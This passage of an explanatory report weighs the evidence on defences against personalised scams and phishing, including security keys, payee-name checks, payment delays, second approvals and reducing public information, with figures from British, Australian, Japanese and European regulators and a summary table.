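If the Indiana students' accounts had required security keys, the passwords they entered after emails from supposed friends would have been useless on their own. Because some people will always click, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* advises employers to require a second proof of identity and to limit what each account can reach, so that one mistake does less damage.

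Japan's regulator, the Financial Services Agency (2026), asked brokers to make phishing-resistant logins compulsory by the end of June 2026. Attackers had been hijacking brokerage accounts, selling the customers' investments and buying obscure shares that the attackers already owned, which pushed up the price. Kirui (2025), in *Japan’s Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May*, reports 2,910 unauthorised trades through hijacked accounts in April 2025 and 2,289 in May. The new logins can't explain this fall, which came long before the deadline. Attackers were also moving from large firms to smaller ones, so a firm that protects itself may partly shift the attacks to other firms.

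None of this would stop the fake bank caller, who never needs to log in. The woman goes to her bank's real website, uses her real key and sends the money herself. Mitch's attackers didn't try to log in to his account either.

European figures suggest how much fraud gets past login checks in this way. Since 2020, the European Union has required strong authentication, typically two separate proofs of identity, for many electronic payments. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require these checks. The benefit was less clear for bank transfers, where fraud caused losses of €2.2 billion in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of those losses, mainly because scammers had tricked them into paying.

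### Checking the payee's name

Banks in Britain and Australia use a service called Confirmation of Payee to check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. In the Australian version, the customer enters a name and account number for a first payment, the recipient's bank reports a match, a close match or no match, and the customer decides whether to pay. If the fake bank caller says the safe account is in the woman's own name, this check should expose him.

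The fraudster can prepare for a name check, though. He can tell the victim to enter the name of the person whose account he is using, or warn her that new safe accounts always show a mismatch. He may even have an account in the right name. Mitch's $9,800 went to an online bank account that someone had opened as "Mitch", so a name check would have found a match.

The early British evidence may overstate how much the check reduces fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) estimates that after the six largest banking groups introduced the check, the relevant scams fell by about 10% in value relative to firms without it. But the regulator also found that more fraud was going to those other firms. For example, if two groups of banks each receive £100 million from scams, and the check makes criminals move £5 million from one group to the other, the first group will receive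 £95 million and the second £105 million. Scams will be almost 10% lower at the banks with the check than at the others, even though victims lose as much as before.

The Payment Systems Regulator expected that extending Confirmation of Payee to more firms would prevent about £4 million of fraud a year, and thought this was probably an underestimate. In 2018 it had forecast that the check would save around £150 million a year. The consumer group Which? said the 2018 forecast was too high because gaps in coverage left criminals with plenty of other accounts to use. Wider coverage should reduce this problem, but it also made the check's effect harder to measure. In *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the regulator accepted that its existing data collection would not be enough.

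Australia's banks launched their name-checking service in July 2025. *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026), by Australian Payments Plus, the company that built the service, reports that customers of one bank abandoned more than 450,000 payments after seeing "no match". Just over 10,000 of those payments, or about 2%, were going to accounts on an industry list of suspected criminal accounts. Some of the rest may have been scams that used unlisted accounts, but many were probably honest payments with a misspelt or outdated name, which customers may have corrected before paying.

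ANZ, a large Australian bank, reports that its customers' scam losses fell by about 24% between October 2025 and June 2026. The bank was also using other measures, so the name check may explain only part of the drop.

A mismatch can be most useful when it leads to a further check. One customer in Newcastle, New South Wales, was about to pay $6,000 to a business that seemed legitimate, but the account details didn't match. Branch staff suggested looking up the firm's registration and insurance. The customer returned the next day and said it was a scam.

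### Delays and second approvals

Delaying a payment gives the victim time to calm down and speak to someone else. The delay has to come before the money leaves, because British bank transfers arrive almost immediately and most of the money is never recovered. In the year after October 2024, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable scam claims.

That figure comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half. This gives both banks a reason to stop a scam that the customer has not noticed. Many banks responded with closer monitoring and more targeted warnings, and some now hold risky payments.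 Specialist staff also ring customers to try to "break the spell".

Scam losses on the main transfer system were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Customers showed no sign of having become more careful, and only 24% of them knew about the refund rule. Losses fell most at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, which also suggests that the banks' actions helped reduce them.

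The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation had no comparison group. It also can't show how much delays achieved, because Frontier Economics excluded both payee-name checks and the law on delayed payments from its scope.

Banks spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on the changes, less than the £73 million reduction in fraud. But losses from scam payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase by pushing criminals towards payments abroad, the net reduction would be only about £34 million, less than the banks spent. Frontier Economics couldn't determine how much of the increase the rule had caused. It considers its estimate of the benefits conservative, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

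Delays also affect honest customers. After the rule began, scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent. If a bank held half of the fraudulent money and 1% of the honest money, it would delay about £10,000 of honest payments for every £58 of fraud it caught. Banks therefore try to hold only payments that look unusual. The evaluation found some extra friction, mainly for risky payments such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, but the use of bank transfers still grew each year.

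A delay works least well against a fraudster who has planned for it, for example by coaching the victim to lie to bank staff. In a romance scam, the criminal can easily wait another day.

Requiring a second person to approve a payment can help if that person checks the request separately. Suppose a convincing story fools each of two employees 30% of the time. If they judge it independently, it fools both 9% of the time. If the second employee takes the first one's word for it, it still fools both 30% of the time. At the British energy company that paid a fraudster using a clone of the chief executive's voice, a second approver would have needed to ring the real chief executive rather than ask a colleague what the caller had said.

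### Reducing public information

Removing some personal details from the internet may achieve little, even though it should leave deceivers with fewer true anchors. In the Braunschweig field test, AI-written messages worked at least as well on people with short public profiles as on people with long ones. Cutting a long profile down to a short one could even help a weak model.

Deleting all personal information might help more, since the researchers couldn't personalise messages to people who didn't appear in their search. But nobody in the experiment deleted any information. Many employees also can't delete everything. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* points out that universities and public bodies have to publish names, roles and email addresses so that people can contact them. The researchers recommend removing only unnecessary details.

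Deleting a web page also does not erase stolen records, such as the woman's card number and purchases. Mitch's attackers knew his former addresses and employers, apparently from public records that he would have struggled to remove.

Organisations such as banks can do more by no longer accepting facts like an address or a mother's maiden name as proof of identity. A thief then gains less by learning them. Customers can likewise refuse to treat a caller's knowledge of such facts as proof that the call is from their bank.

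### The defences compared

| Defence | Best evidence | Tested against personalised deception? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on an independent number | Individual cases, such as Mitch's | In real attacks, but without a success rate | The target stays on the line or asks the wrong question |
| Code word | Opinions of 14 people after cloned-voice calls | The study did not measure this | People forget the word or reveal it |
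| Lateral reading | School trial by Wineburg and colleagues | No, the trial was about judging online material | A search confirms a real name that the deceiver has borrowed |
| Security key or passkey | Google's records of real attacks | Yes, against targeted attacks on accounts | The customer can still choose to pay a criminal |
| Payee-name check | Relevant scams about 10% lower than at British firms without it | On real scams, but not separately for personalised ones | Criminals use other accounts or explain the mismatch |
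| Payment delays and second approvals | British scam losses 21% lower after a wider set of changes | On real scams, but not separately for personalised ones | The fraudster coaches the victim, or the second person repeats the first one's mistake |
| Less public information | Click rates for people with long and short profiles | Only indirectly, because nobody removed any information | A few facts are enough, and stolen records remain |
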